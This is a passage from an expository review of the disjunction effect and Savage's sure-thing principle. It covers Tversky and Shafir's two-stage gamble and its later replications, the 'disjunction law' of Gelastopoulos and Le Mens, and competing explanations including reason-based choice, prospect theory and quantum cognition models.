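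It is less clear that the sure-thing principle applies here. You can't influence the other player, so it does apply under Pearl's causal condition. But if you think people tend to choose as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose you think the other player has an 80% chance of making the same choice as you. With the amounts above, you would expect 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $2 = $6.80 if you cooperate and 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $10 = $5.20 if you compete. Once you know the other player's move, this reasoning no longer applies, and competing earns more. Jeffrey's version of the principle excludes cases where states depend on acts in this way, so a player who reasons like this doesn't violate it.

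Shafir and Tversky explain the results of both the game and the gamble as failures of "consequentialism", by which they mean thinking through each branch of a decision, such as what you would want if the other player cooperated and what you would want if they competed. The consequentialism that connects the informal principle to P2 is different, and only asks you to ignore what can no longer happen. You could do that and still fail in Shafir and Tversky's sense, by having sensible preferences on every branch but never working them out. Shafir and Tversky apply the same diagnosis to Newcomb's problem, in which you choose between boxes that a predictor filled earlier, and to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards you need to turn over to test a rule.

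### When people see their own answers

If people refuse the second bet because they haven't thought through the cases, they should stop refusing once they do. Tversky and Shafir report in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* that people follow the principle when they are aware of what they would prefer after each result. The students in the main experiment had little chance to notice these preferences, because the versions were spread over two and a half weeks with other problems in between.

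Shafir and colleagues conclude that people find the axioms of rational choice persuasive when they notice that the axioms apply, but don't reliably follow them otherwise. This fits Savage's view of his postulates as a way to catch your own inconsistencies, and it suggests that most of the 26 students would have considered their refusal a mistake.

Another interpretation is that people who have just written "accept" twice write it a third time to look consistent, without being convinced. To distinguish the two interpretations, researchers would need to present the problem again later, without the earlier answers in view, and see whether people still accept.

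### How it differs from Ellsberg's urns

*A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* treats the coin problem and Ellsberg's paradox together as violations of the sure-thing principle. But ambiguity can't play any part in the coin problem, because all the probabilities are known. Someone who accepts the second bet without knowing the first result has a 25% chance of finishing $400 up, a 50% chance of finishing $100 up and a 25% chance of finishing $200 down.

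In their usual versions, maxmin, Choquet expected utility and the smooth model therefore all imply that anyone who accepts the second gamble after a known win and after a known loss should also accept it when the first result is unknown. Even Segal's two-stage account implies this, because accepting raises the value of both second stages and so of the whole lottery.

The coin problem also does not test P2 itself, because two of the three answers come from people who already know how the first toss went. To test P2, you would have to ask people before they knew the result to compare plans such as "accept if I won, refuse if I lost" with accepting or refusing whatever happened. A student could satisfy P2 in all of those comparisons, always preferring to refuse, and then accept after hearing the result. That student would violate dynamic consistency by failing to carry out a plan.

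## Does the two-stage violation hold up?

Psychologists call Tversky and Shafir's finding in the coin problem the *disjunction effect*. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that researchers use this name for two things. One is an individual-level violation, where the same person accepts the second bet after a win and after a loss but refuses it when the result is unknown. The other is an aggregate pattern, where a smaller share of people accept when the result is unknown than after either a win or a loss. Many experiments have measured only the aggregate pattern.

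### What acceptance rates can show

The invented population below would produce exactly the rates that Tversky and Shafir found in their three separate groups (69%, 57% and 38%), and nobody in it violates the principle.

| Type of person | Share | After a win | After a loss | Without knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 38% | yes | yes | yes |
| Accepts only after a win | 31% | yes | no | no |
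| Accepts only after a loss | 19% | no | yes | no |
| Never accepts | 12% | no | no | no |

The sure-thing principle constrains only people who would accept the second gamble whether they won or lost the first, and people who would refuse it either way. These people make the same choice when they don't know the first result. The others might want to gamble only with money they have already won, or only to win back a loss. If they don't know the first result, they can't tell whether their reason applies, and they may sensibly refuse.

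Gelastopoulos and Le Mens worked out how few people must accept the second gamble without knowing the outcome of the first to prove that somebody violated the principle. Suppose 90% of people would accept after a win and 80% after a loss. Then at most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% would accept in both. By the principle, all of those people should also accept without knowing the outcome. If fewer than 70% do, some of them must have violated it.

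Let *w*, *l* and *u* be the shares who accept after a win, after a loss and without knowing. The same reasoning gives *u* ≥ *w* + *l* − 1. There is also an upper limit. Anyone who would refuse after either result should refuse without knowing, so everyone who accepts without knowing must be willing to accept after at least one of the results. There can't be more than *w* + *l* such people. Together these limits make up what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

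*w* + *l* − 1 ≤ *u* ≤ *w* + *l*

For the three separate groups, the lower limit is 69% + 57% − 100% = 26% and the upper limit is above 100%, so only an acceptance rate below 26% would have proved a violation. The observed rate was 38%. The holiday problem doesn't prove a violation either, since its lower limit is 11% and 32% bought the trip without knowing their exam result. The prisoner's dilemma does, because cooperation without knowing the other player's choice was far above its upper limit of 19%.

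Gelastopoulos and Le Mens prove that whenever these three rates satisfy the law, some population that follows the principle could have produced them, so no stricter test of the rates is possible. But rates that satisfy the law don't show that people follow the principle. If half of a population would accept after either result but refuse without knowing the result, and the other half would do the opposite, everyone would violate the principle, yet all three rates would be 50%.

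Lambdin and Burdsal (2007, *The disjunction effect reexamined*) had already shown that the aggregate pattern doesn't prove individual-level violations, and they concluded that experiments with separate groups are unsuitable for testing the principle. The disjunction law makes an exception for extreme rates, but the rates for the gamble are nowhere near extreme enough, so the evidence has to come from people who answered all three versions. Tversky and Shafir's 98 students also pass the law as a group (the lower limit is 28% and the observed rate 36%), although 30 of them violated the principle. Of these, 26 refused the second gamble only when they didn't know the outcome of the first, and 4 accepted it only then.

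### The law of total probability

Many researchers have a different reason to care about the aggregate pattern. They think it violates a theorem of probability. Let *G* be the event that a person takes the second bet, and *W* and *L* the events that the first bet was won or lost. The law of total probability is:

*P(G)* = *P(W)* × *P(G|W)* + *P(L)* × *P(G|L)*

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, so *P(G)* must lie between them. With a fair coin and acceptance rates of 69% and 57%, it should be 63%, but the observed rate was 38%, below both.

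This has encouraged some psychologists to replace ordinary probability with the mathematics of quantum theory, where the law can fail. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017), for example, compares the gamble with the double-slit experiment in physics. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) describes the sure-thing principle as a psychological version of the law, and *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) concludes that people who violate the principle violate classical probability theory.

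Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reply that being told you have won is different from having won. Suppose 200 members of the invented population above toss the first coin, and 100 win and 100 lose. If nobody tells them the result, it can't affect their choices, so 38 of the winners and 38 of the losers accept. The overall rate is then also 38%, as the law requires. If you do tell them, 69 of the winners and 57 of the losers accept, which makes 126 out of 200, or 63%, so the law holds here too.

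The conflict appears only if you take the 38% from the people who weren't told and the other two rates from the people who were. Write *Pᵤ* for probabilities when the result is hidden and *Pᵣ* for probabilities when it is revealed. The equation that fails is then:

*Pᵤ(G)* = *P(W)* × *Pᵣ(G|W)* + *P(L)* × *Pᵣ(G|L)*

No theorem implies this equation, because it mixes two probability distributions. Revealing the result is an intervention by the experimenter, and it can change what people choose. Pearl distinguishes learning a fact from bringing it about for much the same reason. The sure-thing principle doesn't imply the equation either, since everyone in the invented population follows the principle and the equation still fails.

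The principle also doesn't follow from the law. In the population where everyone violates the principle and all three rates are 50%, the law holds whether or not you reveal the result. A person can believe the coin is fair, calculate correctly with probabilities, and still choose inconsistently.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also call the aggregate pattern irrelevant to the study of decision making, which seems too strong. Suppose that everyone has the same tastes but answers with some error, and is more likely to accept the more they stand to gain by accepting. For someone who maximises expected utility, the gain from accepting without knowing the outcome is the average of the gains after a win and after a loss, so their chance of accepting must lie between their chances in the two known cases. In a population of such people, a rate of 38% would count against expected utility. The main consequence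 of the mixed equation is therefore a reasonable prediction if people are alike, even though the equation isn't a law. The invented population departs from this prediction because its members differ in a very particular way.

Broekaert and colleagues take a similar position, explaining that by violating the law of total probability they mean violating a prediction derived from it. They also described the hidden result to participants as exactly "won or lost", in case people had been picturing something vaguer.

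The argument about revealing results also does not apply to some experiments. In Croson's games, people only guessed the other player's move, so they learned nothing new. If guessing changes what they choose, there must be another explanation.

Researchers still disagree about the disjunction effect. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) models it with quantum-like interference, although it acknowledges in a footnote that testing the sure-thing principle requires the same participant in each condition. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) models the prisoner's dilemma results without quantum probability.

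### Repeating the gamble

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, asked whether the effect exists for two-step gambles at all. Broekaert and colleagues summarise their four experiments, none of which found a significant effect:

- the original amounts, converted into Austrian schillings, with separate groups
- smaller amounts, also with separate groups
- smaller amounts, with the same people answering all three versions
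- real money

In the real-money experiment, students risked their own money, and the experimenters surprised them at the end by cancelling their debts. The results were no different from those with imaginary money. Broekaert and colleagues note that people who agree to such an experiment may be unusually fond of risk. The experiment in which the same people answered all three versions had only 35 participants.

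Lambdin and Burdsal gave the coin problem to 55 people, who saw the three versions together in random order. 64% accepted after a win, 47% after a loss and 38% without knowing the outcome, so the aggregate pattern appeared, though the gap was smaller than in 1992.

Broekaert and colleagues ran the largest experiments on the gamble, paying American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk $0.90 each. The workers considered five imaginary bets, including the original, each with an even chance of winning one amount or losing half as much. The prizes ranged from $50 to $400. Some questions were disguised attention checks that told people which answer to give, and the analysis left out anyone who failed them.

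In the first experiment, 94 people answered all three versions at every stake, in random order. Their acceptance rate when the first result was hidden lay between their rates after a win and after a loss, as it should. Another 118 people saw only the known results, and 114 saw only the hidden one. At the lowest stake, 68% of those who knew the result accepted after a win and 71% after a loss, while 87% of those who didn't know it accepted. This is the opposite of the 1992 pattern, but it was the most extreme of five comparisons and wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

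The second experiment tested whether the order of the questions matters. It had 1,119 complete responses, 822 of them from people who passed the attention checks. Of these 822, 407 answered all the questions with known results before those with a hidden result, and 415 did the reverse. When the known results came first, the acceptance rate for a hidden result again lay between the rates for the two known results. When the hidden result came first, people accepted more often with the result hidden than in either known case (*p* < 0.00001 against the higher known rate).

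The participants also differed in their attitude to risk. Each of them answered ten questions about a single bet with no earlier bet, two at each stake. Broekaert and colleagues counted the 393 people who accepted all ten as less risk averse, and the other 429 as more risk averse. The less risk-averse people showed no significant effect in either order. Among the more risk-averse people, the result depended on the order:

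| Order of questions | More risk-averse people | Result without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Known results first | 207 | slightly lower acceptance (*p* = 0.045, or 0.062 with a correction for ties) |
| Hidden result first | 222 | higher acceptance than in either known case (*p* = 0.0002 and below) |

Broekaert and colleagues speculate that cautious people who have just imagined several losses carry that experience over into the questions where the result is hidden. Tversky and Shafir also asked their 98 students the questions with known results first, so order may have contributed to the 36% in that experiment, but it can't have produced the 38% in the separate groups.

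Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, stayed closer to the original. They gave the gamble and the holiday problem to 890 people on Mechanical Turk, randomly assigning them to see either one version or all of them. They compared their results with those of 1992 using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (people choose the same way whichever version they see) to 1 (the version completely determines the choice).

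| Problem | 1992 | Replication | 95% interval in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday, with the option of paying to know | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Gamble | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.20 |

The holiday effect came back at least as strongly as before, but the gamble effect did not, and the results were very similar when the same people saw all the versions. The figure of 0.11 for the gamble may overstate the remaining effect, because Cramér's V picks up any difference between the versions, including the ordinary difference between people who have won and people who have lost. If 69% accepted after a win, 57% after a loss and 63% without knowing, there would be no disjunction effect, but V would still be about 0.10. Still, a small effect isn't ruled out, since the interval around 0.11 reaches 0.20 and the interval for the original result starts at 0.14.

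Differences in wording probably don't explain the failure to replicate. Bagassi and Macchi (2006), in *Pragmatic approach to decision making under uncertainty*, rewrote both problems and concluded that the effect depends on irrelevant goals in the original text, not on uncertainty. If those goals fully explained the effect, a very close copy of the original text should have reproduced it for the gamble.

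### The eight answer patterns

When the same people answer all three versions, there are eight possible combinations of answers. Broekaert and colleagues collected the frequencies of these combinations from several experiments. In the table, each pattern lists the answers after a win, after a loss and without knowing the outcome. The figures for Broekaert and colleagues are for the original stakes of $200 and $100. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

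| Pattern | 1992 (98 people) | Kühberger and colleagues (35) | Lambdin and Burdsal (55) | Broekaert and colleagues, random order (94) | Same, known first (407) | Same, hidden first (415) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 14% | 29% | 22% | 23% | 37% | 32% |
| no, yes, yes | 6% | 0% | 4% | 24% | 19% | 20% |
| yes, no, yes | 11% | 11% | 11% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| no, no, yes (violates) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
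| yes, yes, no (violates) | 27% | 9% | 16% | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| no, yes, no | 12% | 0% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| yes, no, no | 17% | 31% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| no, no, no | 8% | 17% | 25% | 11% | 8% | 9% |

"Yes, yes, no" was the most common pattern in 1992 but not in any of the later experiments. It was among the rarer patterns in the experiments by Broekaert and colleagues, who report no evidence that people violated the sure-thing principle.

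Lambdin and Burdsal think the right test takes only the people who accepted the gamble in both known cases and counts how many refused it when they did not know the outcome. They argued that the results of Kühberger and colleagues may be significant by this test. The number who refused was 26 of 40 in the 1992 study, 3 of 13 for Kühberger and colleagues, and 9 of 21 for Lambdin and Burdsal. In the three samples of Broekaert and colleagues, the share was 17% or 18%.

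Someone who nearly always takes such a bet will occasionally refuse it by mistake, and in this test one refusal in three questions looks like a violation. Broekaert and colleagues therefore object to treating the three answers as three settled decisions. They think each answer is partly a matter of chance, with a probability that depends on the person and the bet. Slips could well explain refusal rates of 17% or 18%, but the 65% from 1992 is too high for that unless the students' preferences were very unsettled.

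### Were the 1992 answers related to one another?

The students' preferences may indeed have been unsettled. Suppose that each student's three answers had nothing to do with one another, so that you could learn nothing about one answer from the other two. The share with the pattern "yes, yes, no" would then be the product of the separate rates. Of the 98 students, 69% accepted after a win, 59% accepted after a loss and 64% refused without knowing, so you would expect 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 = 0.26. The observed share was 0.27. The other seven patterns fit just as well:

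| Pattern | Students in 1992 | Expected if the answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 14 | 14.4 |
| no, yes, yes | 6 | 6.3 |
| yes, no, yes | 11 | 9.9 |
| no, no, yes | 4 | 4.4 |
| yes, yes, no | 26 | 25.9 |
| no, yes, no | 12 | 11.4 |
| yes, no, no | 17 | 17.8 |
| no, no, no | 8 | 7.9 |

Even if the answers were unrelated, a sample of 98 people would fit that pattern this closely only about once in a hundred times, so some of the agreement must be luck. But the answers show no sign of a connection. Of the 40 students who accepted in both known cases, 35% accepted without knowing the outcome. Of the 12 who refused in both, 33% accepted without knowing. The sure-thing principle implies 100% and 0%.

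In the later experiments, the answers were clearly related:

| | 1992 | Kühberger and colleagues | Lambdin and Burdsal | Broekaert and colleagues, random order | Same, known first | Same, hidden first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without knowing, among those who accepted in both known cases | 35% | 77% | 57% | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Accepted without knowing, among those who refused in both | 33% | 14% | 7% | 35% | 28% | 44% |
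| Share with "yes, yes, no" if the answers were unrelated | 26% | 17% | 19% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Actual share | 27% | 9% | 16% | 5% | 8% | 7% |

So the 26 students don't seem to be a distinct group who habitually refuse when they don't know the outcome. Shafir and Tversky emphasized that this pattern of answers was the most common, but anyone could have predicted that from the three acceptance rates. The individual answers add little to the evidence from the rates.

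This doesn't mean that the students chose at random. Careless answers would have pulled all three rates towards one half, and the drop when the result was hidden is too large to be chance. Answers varied between students for reasons that didn't carry over from one version to the next, but the version still affected their choices.

It also doesn't mean that the students followed the sure-thing principle. There are three ways to read the unrelated answers:

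- Every student had roughly the same chances of accepting, 69%, 59% and 36%. Then the 26 students are no more guilty than the rest, but the typical student's tendencies conflict with expected utility, because the chance of accepting without knowing should lie between 59% and 69%.
- Each student had fixed preferences, which happened to be unrelated across the three versions. Then 30 of the 98 violated the principle. This is hard to believe, since you would expect a cautious person to refuse more often in every version.
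- The students' preferences changed over the two and a half weeks between the first question and the last. Then perhaps nobody violated the principle, which concerns a person's preferences at one time.

The third reading would clear the students of violating the principle if they had lost interest in gambling by the last question, but that can't have happened in the separate groups. The separate groups' answers could instead come from the mixture of types in the invented population above, where nobody has the pattern "yes, yes, no" and each person's answers are strongly related. Explaining both experiments without a violation would require a loss of interest in one, an unusual mixture of types in the other, and a coincidence that made their three numbers almost the same. Together, the 1992 experiments are better evidence against the principle than either is alone.

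Doubt about the violation comes mainly from later attempts to reproduce it. The experiments in which people answered all three versions in one session aren't a fair test of the original claim. Tversky and Shafir gave 87 students the three versions on one page. According to Broekaert and colleagues, those students accepted the second gamble more often when they didn't know the first result than when they knew they had won or knew they had lost. Tversky and Shafir attributed this to students noticing their own preferences. People who answer everything within ten minutes may do the same, even if the questions are shuffled.

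That excuse doesn't apply to the separate groups, where nobody sees more than one kind of result. Kühberger and colleagues tried the gamble twice with separate groups, Broekaert and colleagues tried it at five stakes, and Ziano and colleagues used a close copy of the original with a much larger sample. None of them found the drop that Tversky and Shafir found with 213 students. Most likely, the effect in the gamble is much smaller than it looked in 1992, or it depends on something about those students or that setting that nobody has identified.

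If each person answers each version only once, experimenters can't tell a violation of the principle from a change of mind. To find out whether individuals violate it, they would need to ask each person each version several times, in a random order and spread over weeks. They could then estimate that person's chances of accepting after a win, after a loss and without knowing the outcome, and see whether the last is reliably below the other two.

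## Explanations of the two-stage choices

The coin problem has the weakest evidence of the cases that an explanation has to cover. There is better evidence that people put off buying the holiday until they know their exam result, and that they cooperate more when they don't know the other player's move. An explanation also has to allow for the later coin experiments, in which hiding the first result reduced acceptance much less than in 1992, or not at all.

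### Different reasons for the same choice

If you have won $200, you can tell yourself that you will be ahead even if you lose the second bet. If you have lost $100, the second bet is your chance to recover the loss. If you don't know the result of the first bet, you can't tell which of these reasons applies. Shafir and colleagues think that many people then refuse because they have no definite reason to accept. In the holiday problem, the trip is a reward if you passed and a consolation if you failed, but you can't see it as either until the result comes out.

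More broadly, they think that people facing a hard decision look for an argument that justifies one option, instead of giving each option a value and choosing the one with the highest. They call this *reason-based choice*. In one example, they described a one-day sale of CD players to three groups of students. The sale included a popular Sony model at a very low price.

| What the shop offers | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
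|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

A second good offer made people more likely to buy nothing, since they had reasons to buy either player and no easy way to choose. A bad second offer didn't have this effect, and if anything made the Sony look better.

These rates come from separate groups, but they are more informative than those for the gamble. If everyone picked the option they valued most, adding an option could never make more people wait. The students might have taken the second bargain as a sign that good deals were common, so the experimenters also ran a version with real payoffs. They offered students a metal pen in exchange for $1.50, and 75% took it. When they offered a choice between that pen and two plastic pens, only 47% took either.

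Reason-based choice also explains why people stopped refusing the second bet when the first paid either $600 or $300. They could then say "I'll be ahead whatever happens", a single reason that covers both cases.

The main weakness of the reason-based account is that it is vague. Shafir and colleagues admit that almost anything can count as a reason, so you can rationalise any decision afterwards. "I'd want to play whichever way it went" sounds like a good reason to accept the second gamble without knowing the result of the first, and the account doesn't explain why so few of the 1992 students thought of it.

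### Leaving the first bet out

Tversky and Shafir also gave an explanation based on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky had proposed in 1979. In this theory, people care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than their total wealth. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Shafir also assumed that people who know the result of the first bet add it to the possible outcomes of the second, while people who don't know it leave it out and judge the second bet as if they were starting from zero.

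Broekaert and colleagues write the value of a gain of *x* dollars as *x*ᵃ and the value of a loss of *x* dollars as −*x*ᵇ. If, for illustration, *a* is 0.65 and *b* is 0.75, a gain of $200 is worth 200⁰·⁶⁵ = 31.3 and a loss of $100 is worth −100⁰·⁷⁵ = −31.6.

| First result | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | ½*v*(400) + ½*v*(100) = 34.5 | *v*(200) = 31.3 | +3.2 |
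| Lost $100 | ½*v*(100) + ½*v*(−200) = −16.6 | *v*(−100) = −31.6 | +15.0 |
| Hidden | ½*v*(200) + ½*v*(−100) = −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

So you accept after a win, accept after a loss, and narrowly refuse when the result is hidden. The refusal is fragile with these numbers, because you would accept if *b* were 0.74. It is firmer if both exponents are 0.65 and losses count double, because the difference is then −4.3 when the result is hidden and still positive in the other two cases.

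*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* objects that prospect theory isn't sufficient to explain the effect. The objection is right about the value curve, because the proof that expected utility requires accepting the second bet works for a curve of any shape. People refuse because they leave out the first bet. They could already be $200 up or $100 down, but they choose as if nothing had happened yet, which is hard to defend as a considered preference.

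The $600-or-$300 version conflicts with this assumption. If people ignored a hidden result, the second bet would look the same as before and they should have refused it, but 73% accepted. The account can explain this if people count the $300 they are certain to have, because the difference is then +3.3. But the value curve can't be used to predict when people will do this.

The calculation also implies that the second bet is much more attractive after a loss than after a win. In 1992 more people accepted after a win. Broekaert and colleagues found that more people accepted after a loss, as the theory predicts, but their results conflict with the theory in another way. They varied the stakes, and the table shows how much better accepting is than refusing at each stake, calculated with the same exponents.

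| Second bet | After a win | After a loss | Hidden result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $50 or lose $25 | +1.3 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Win $100 or lose $50 | +2.1 | +9.3 | +0.6 |
| Win $200 or lose $100 | +3.2 | +15.0 | −0.2 |
| Win $300 or lose $150 | +4.2 | +19.8 | −1.1 |
| Win $400 or lose $200 | +5.1 | +24.1 | −2.0 |

Prospect theory predicts that when people know the first result, larger stakes will make them keener to play again, but in the experiments larger stakes made them less keen. Broekaert and colleagues tried logarithmic and exponential value curves instead, concluded that neither solved the problem, and abandoned prospect theory for their data.

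That result is stronger evidence against the curve than against the idea that people leave out a hidden result. In every row of the table, the second bet is less attractive after a hidden result than after a known win or a known loss. But people who answered the hidden-result questions first accepted the second bet more often in those questions than in the known-result questions, which is evidence against the idea itself.

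### Not thinking the cases through

Tversky and Shafir suggest in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* that people who are uncertain are often reluctant to think through what each outcome would mean for them. Someone who doesn't consider what they would do after a win or after a loss won't notice that they would make the same choice either way.

Tversky and Shafir treated people's reluctance to think through each outcome as part of the same explanation as their lack of a clear reason to play again. Later researchers separated the two because they predict different things. If people violate the sure-thing principle because winning and losing give them conflicting reasons, they should follow it whenever the same reason applies in both cases. If they violate it because they dislike thinking through cases, uncertainty should put them off even when the reason is the same.

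Wang, Li and Fang (2011), in *Re-examining reasons leading to violations of Savage's sure-thing principle under uncertainty*, tested this with two scenarios, one about a product promotion and the other about job performance. Each scenario had a version in which a different reason supported the choice under each known outcome, and a version in which the same reason supported it under both. The average answer under uncertainty differed significantly from the average of the two known outcomes when there were two reasons, but not when there was one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *A test of "reason-based" and "reluctance-to-think" accounts of the disjunction effect*, also varied the number of reasons and found a smaller disjunction effect when only one was available, which again favours the reason-based account.

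The evidence from Wang and colleagues is helpful but not decisive, because they compared group averages. An answer given without knowing the outcome can differ from the average of the two known cases and still lie between them, which doesn't violate the sure-thing principle. They also gave 60 people in Singapore a version of the holiday problem and found no effect. The average answer was 5.18 after a pass, 3.13 after a fail and 4.13 when the result was unknown, almost halfway between the two. But the exam result clearly mattered to these people, so you would expect a middling answer even from someone who thought both cases through properly.

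The two accounts are also harder to separate than the experiments suggest. A single reason that covers both cases helps people who are looking for a definite reason, but it also helps people who are reluctant to think, because they don't have to consider each case separately. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need a problem in which the reasons differ between the cases but thinking through the cases takes no effort.

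Bagassi and Macchi attribute the effect to irrelevant goals in the wording of the problems. Their account requires neither idea, but it does not easily explain why a close copy of the coin problem failed to reproduce the effect.

### Acting as if you could influence the other player

Reason-based choice extends to the prisoner's dilemma. Shafir and colleagues suggest that the reasons for competing are more compelling once you know the other player's move, because your payoff then depends on you alone. While the move is unknown, the outcome seems to depend on both of you, and mutual cooperation seems achievable.

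In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky also discuss *quasi-magical thinking*, which is acting as if your choice could influence something it can't, without really believing that it does. For example, a voter may feel that turning out will somehow bring out like-minded voters. In the game, you would like both players to cooperate, so you cooperate as if that would make the other player do the same. Once you know the other player's move, there is nothing left to influence, so you compete.

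Quasi-magical thinking differs from treating your own choice as evidence about the other player's. Someone who does the latter believes that people tend to choose alike, and can use that belief to calculate expected utility. A quasi-magical thinker would deny that their choice affects the other player and cooperate anyway, so there is no belief that would make the choice maximise expected utility.

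Croson found that players behave differently after they state a guess about the other player's move. This counts against quasi-magical thinking, because guessing leaves the other player's move as unknown as before, so the urge to influence it should be just as strong. Reluctance to think fits the result better. To state a guess, players have to picture one particular move, and then they can easily see that competing pays more.

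*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* describes another possible explanation, equate-to-differentiate theory. On this theory, players who don't know the other's move pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the other player's. With the payoffs in the earlier example, cooperating costs you $2 whatever the other player does, but it gives the other player $6 more. If you attend mostly to the $6, you cooperate. The theory still needs to explain why not knowing the move would shift your attention, and why players who know that the other has cooperated usually don't cooperate themselves, though they might want to return the favour.

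These explanations do not account for the choices in the two-stage gamble. People who refuse the second bet are not trying to influence the result of the first, and there is no other player to whom they could be generous.

### Quantum models

Some psychologists explain these choices with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that brains work like quantum computers. They borrow a different rule for combining possibilities, under which two possibilities that you haven't yet decided between can strengthen or weaken each other. This effect is called *interference*.

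Take the separate groups in the coin problem, where 69% accepted after a win, 57% after a loss and 38% without knowing. Under ordinary probability, you add the chance that you won and accept, ½ × 0.69 = 0.345, to the chance that you lost and accept, ½ × 0.57 = 0.285, and get 0.63. In a quantum model, each of these two possibilities has an *amplitude*, a number whose square is the probability. Here the amplitudes are √0.345 = 0.587 and √0.285 = 0.534. Think of them as arrows of those lengths, with an angle θ between them. When the result is hidden, you join the arrows end to end first and square the length of the combined arrow afterwards:

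*P*(accept) = 0.345 + 0.285 + 2 × 0.587 × 0.534 × cos θ = 0.63 + 0.627 × cos θ

If the arrows are at right angles, the last term is zero and you get the ordinary answer. If the angle is wider, the arrows partly cancel. *Brainwave Phase Stability* gives 113.49° as the angle that matches the 1992 result. This angle makes the last term −0.25 and the total 0.38. Someone who knows the result has only one arrow, so there is no interference.

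This does not explain the choices yet, because the angle of 113.49° comes from the acceptance rate it is supposed to explain, and changing the angle can produce any rate from almost zero to 100%. A model has to fix the angle in some other way before it predicts anything. *Brainwave Phase Stability* fits an angle of 106.89°, which gives an acceptance rate of 45%, 7 percentage points too high.

*Information Processing by Networks of Quantum Decision Makers* (2017) makes a bolder prediction. It fixes the size of the correction in advance, at an average of 0.25, and takes its direction from people's aversion to uncertainty. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.63 gives exactly the observed 0.38. In the $600-or-$300 version, however, the same drop would have put acceptance at 47%, and the actual figure was 73%. One failure doesn't refute an average over many decisions, but this average isn't much use without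 a way to tell which decisions it applies to.

Broekaert and colleagues built the most detailed model and compared it with two conventional ones. In their quantum model, a person's state of mind has an amplitude for each of four combinations: won and accept, won and refuse, lost and accept, and lost and refuse. The amplitudes change as the person considers the bet, and the person has no definite inclination until they answer. Their Markov model has the same four combinations but uses ordinary probabilities, so the person is always in one definite state. Their logistic model converts the attractiveness of the bet directly into a probability of accepting, without modeling how the person considers it.

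Each model has nine adjustable parameters. In the quantum model, four describe how attractive the bet is after a win or a loss at different stakes, and one sets how strongly people respond to this. One controls how much people switch between imagining a win and imagining a loss, and two describe the influence of neighbouring questions. The last is an angle like the one above, for people who reach the hidden-result questions second. The nine parameters have to account for 30 acceptance rates, from five stakes, three versions and two orders. The researchers fitted the models separately to the less and the more risk-averse participants, and scored how far each model was from the data:

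| Participants | Quantum | Markov | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk averse | 19.0 | 71.0 | 62.2 |
| More risk averse | 23.2 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Lower scores are better, so the quantum model fit the data much better than the other two, and not because it had more parameters. It could put the hidden-result rate above or below both known rates, as the data required, which the design of the other two models prevented. The comparison therefore rules out only those two conventional models. It also doesn't show that the quantum model would predict new data, because the researchers chose its parameters to fit the same data they scored it on.

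*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* argues that a model can reproduce the disjunction effect only if considering the first question disturbs the answer to the second. Quantum models have this property, but so do some classical models that don't follow the usual Bayesian rules. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* accounts for the effect using only ordinary probability.

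The most basic criticism of quantum models concerns the reason for using them. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens showed that the answers to the coin problem and the holiday problem don't violate the classical law of total probability, though *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (2016), for instance, says that both do. They conclude that one of the main arguments for quantum models needs rethinking, but they don't say that the models are useless. That seems fair. A quantum model can still be a compact description of how people's answers depend on order and context, but it has to predict better than the alternatives to be worth using.

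### Which explanations survive the later experiments

A general tendency to refuse when the first result is hidden is hard to reconcile with Broekaert and colleagues' experiments. At the lowest stake in their separate groups, a 25-point drop would have left acceptance at about 45%, but it was 87%. Prospect theory does better at that stake, where it is consistent with acceptance, but it still wrongly predicts the effect of raising the stakes.

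Reason-based choice fits the later results better because it applies only to people whose reason for playing depends on the first result. Many of the later participants seem to have had reasons that didn't depend on it. Nearly half of those in Broekaert and colleagues' second experiment accepted the single bet every time it came up. One participant who always played explained that "it was always monetarily wise to flip the coin again", while another, who never played, thought gambling was foolish. Neither would need to know the first result to decide. If so, the 1992 students may have been less sure what they thought of the bet and so depended more on the first result, but this is only a guess. Reason-based choice also doesn't explain why the more cautious participants accepted more often when the hidden-result questions came first.

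The account is better supported for the holiday problem, where a large replication found the effect again. Students in that problem can pay $5 to wait, much as the shoppers could wait when they had two good CD players to choose from. Prospect theory explains little here, because passing an exam isn't a sum of money that can be added to the price of a trip. Reluctance to think through the outcomes may also contribute, since waiting lets students avoid imagining how they would feel after failing.

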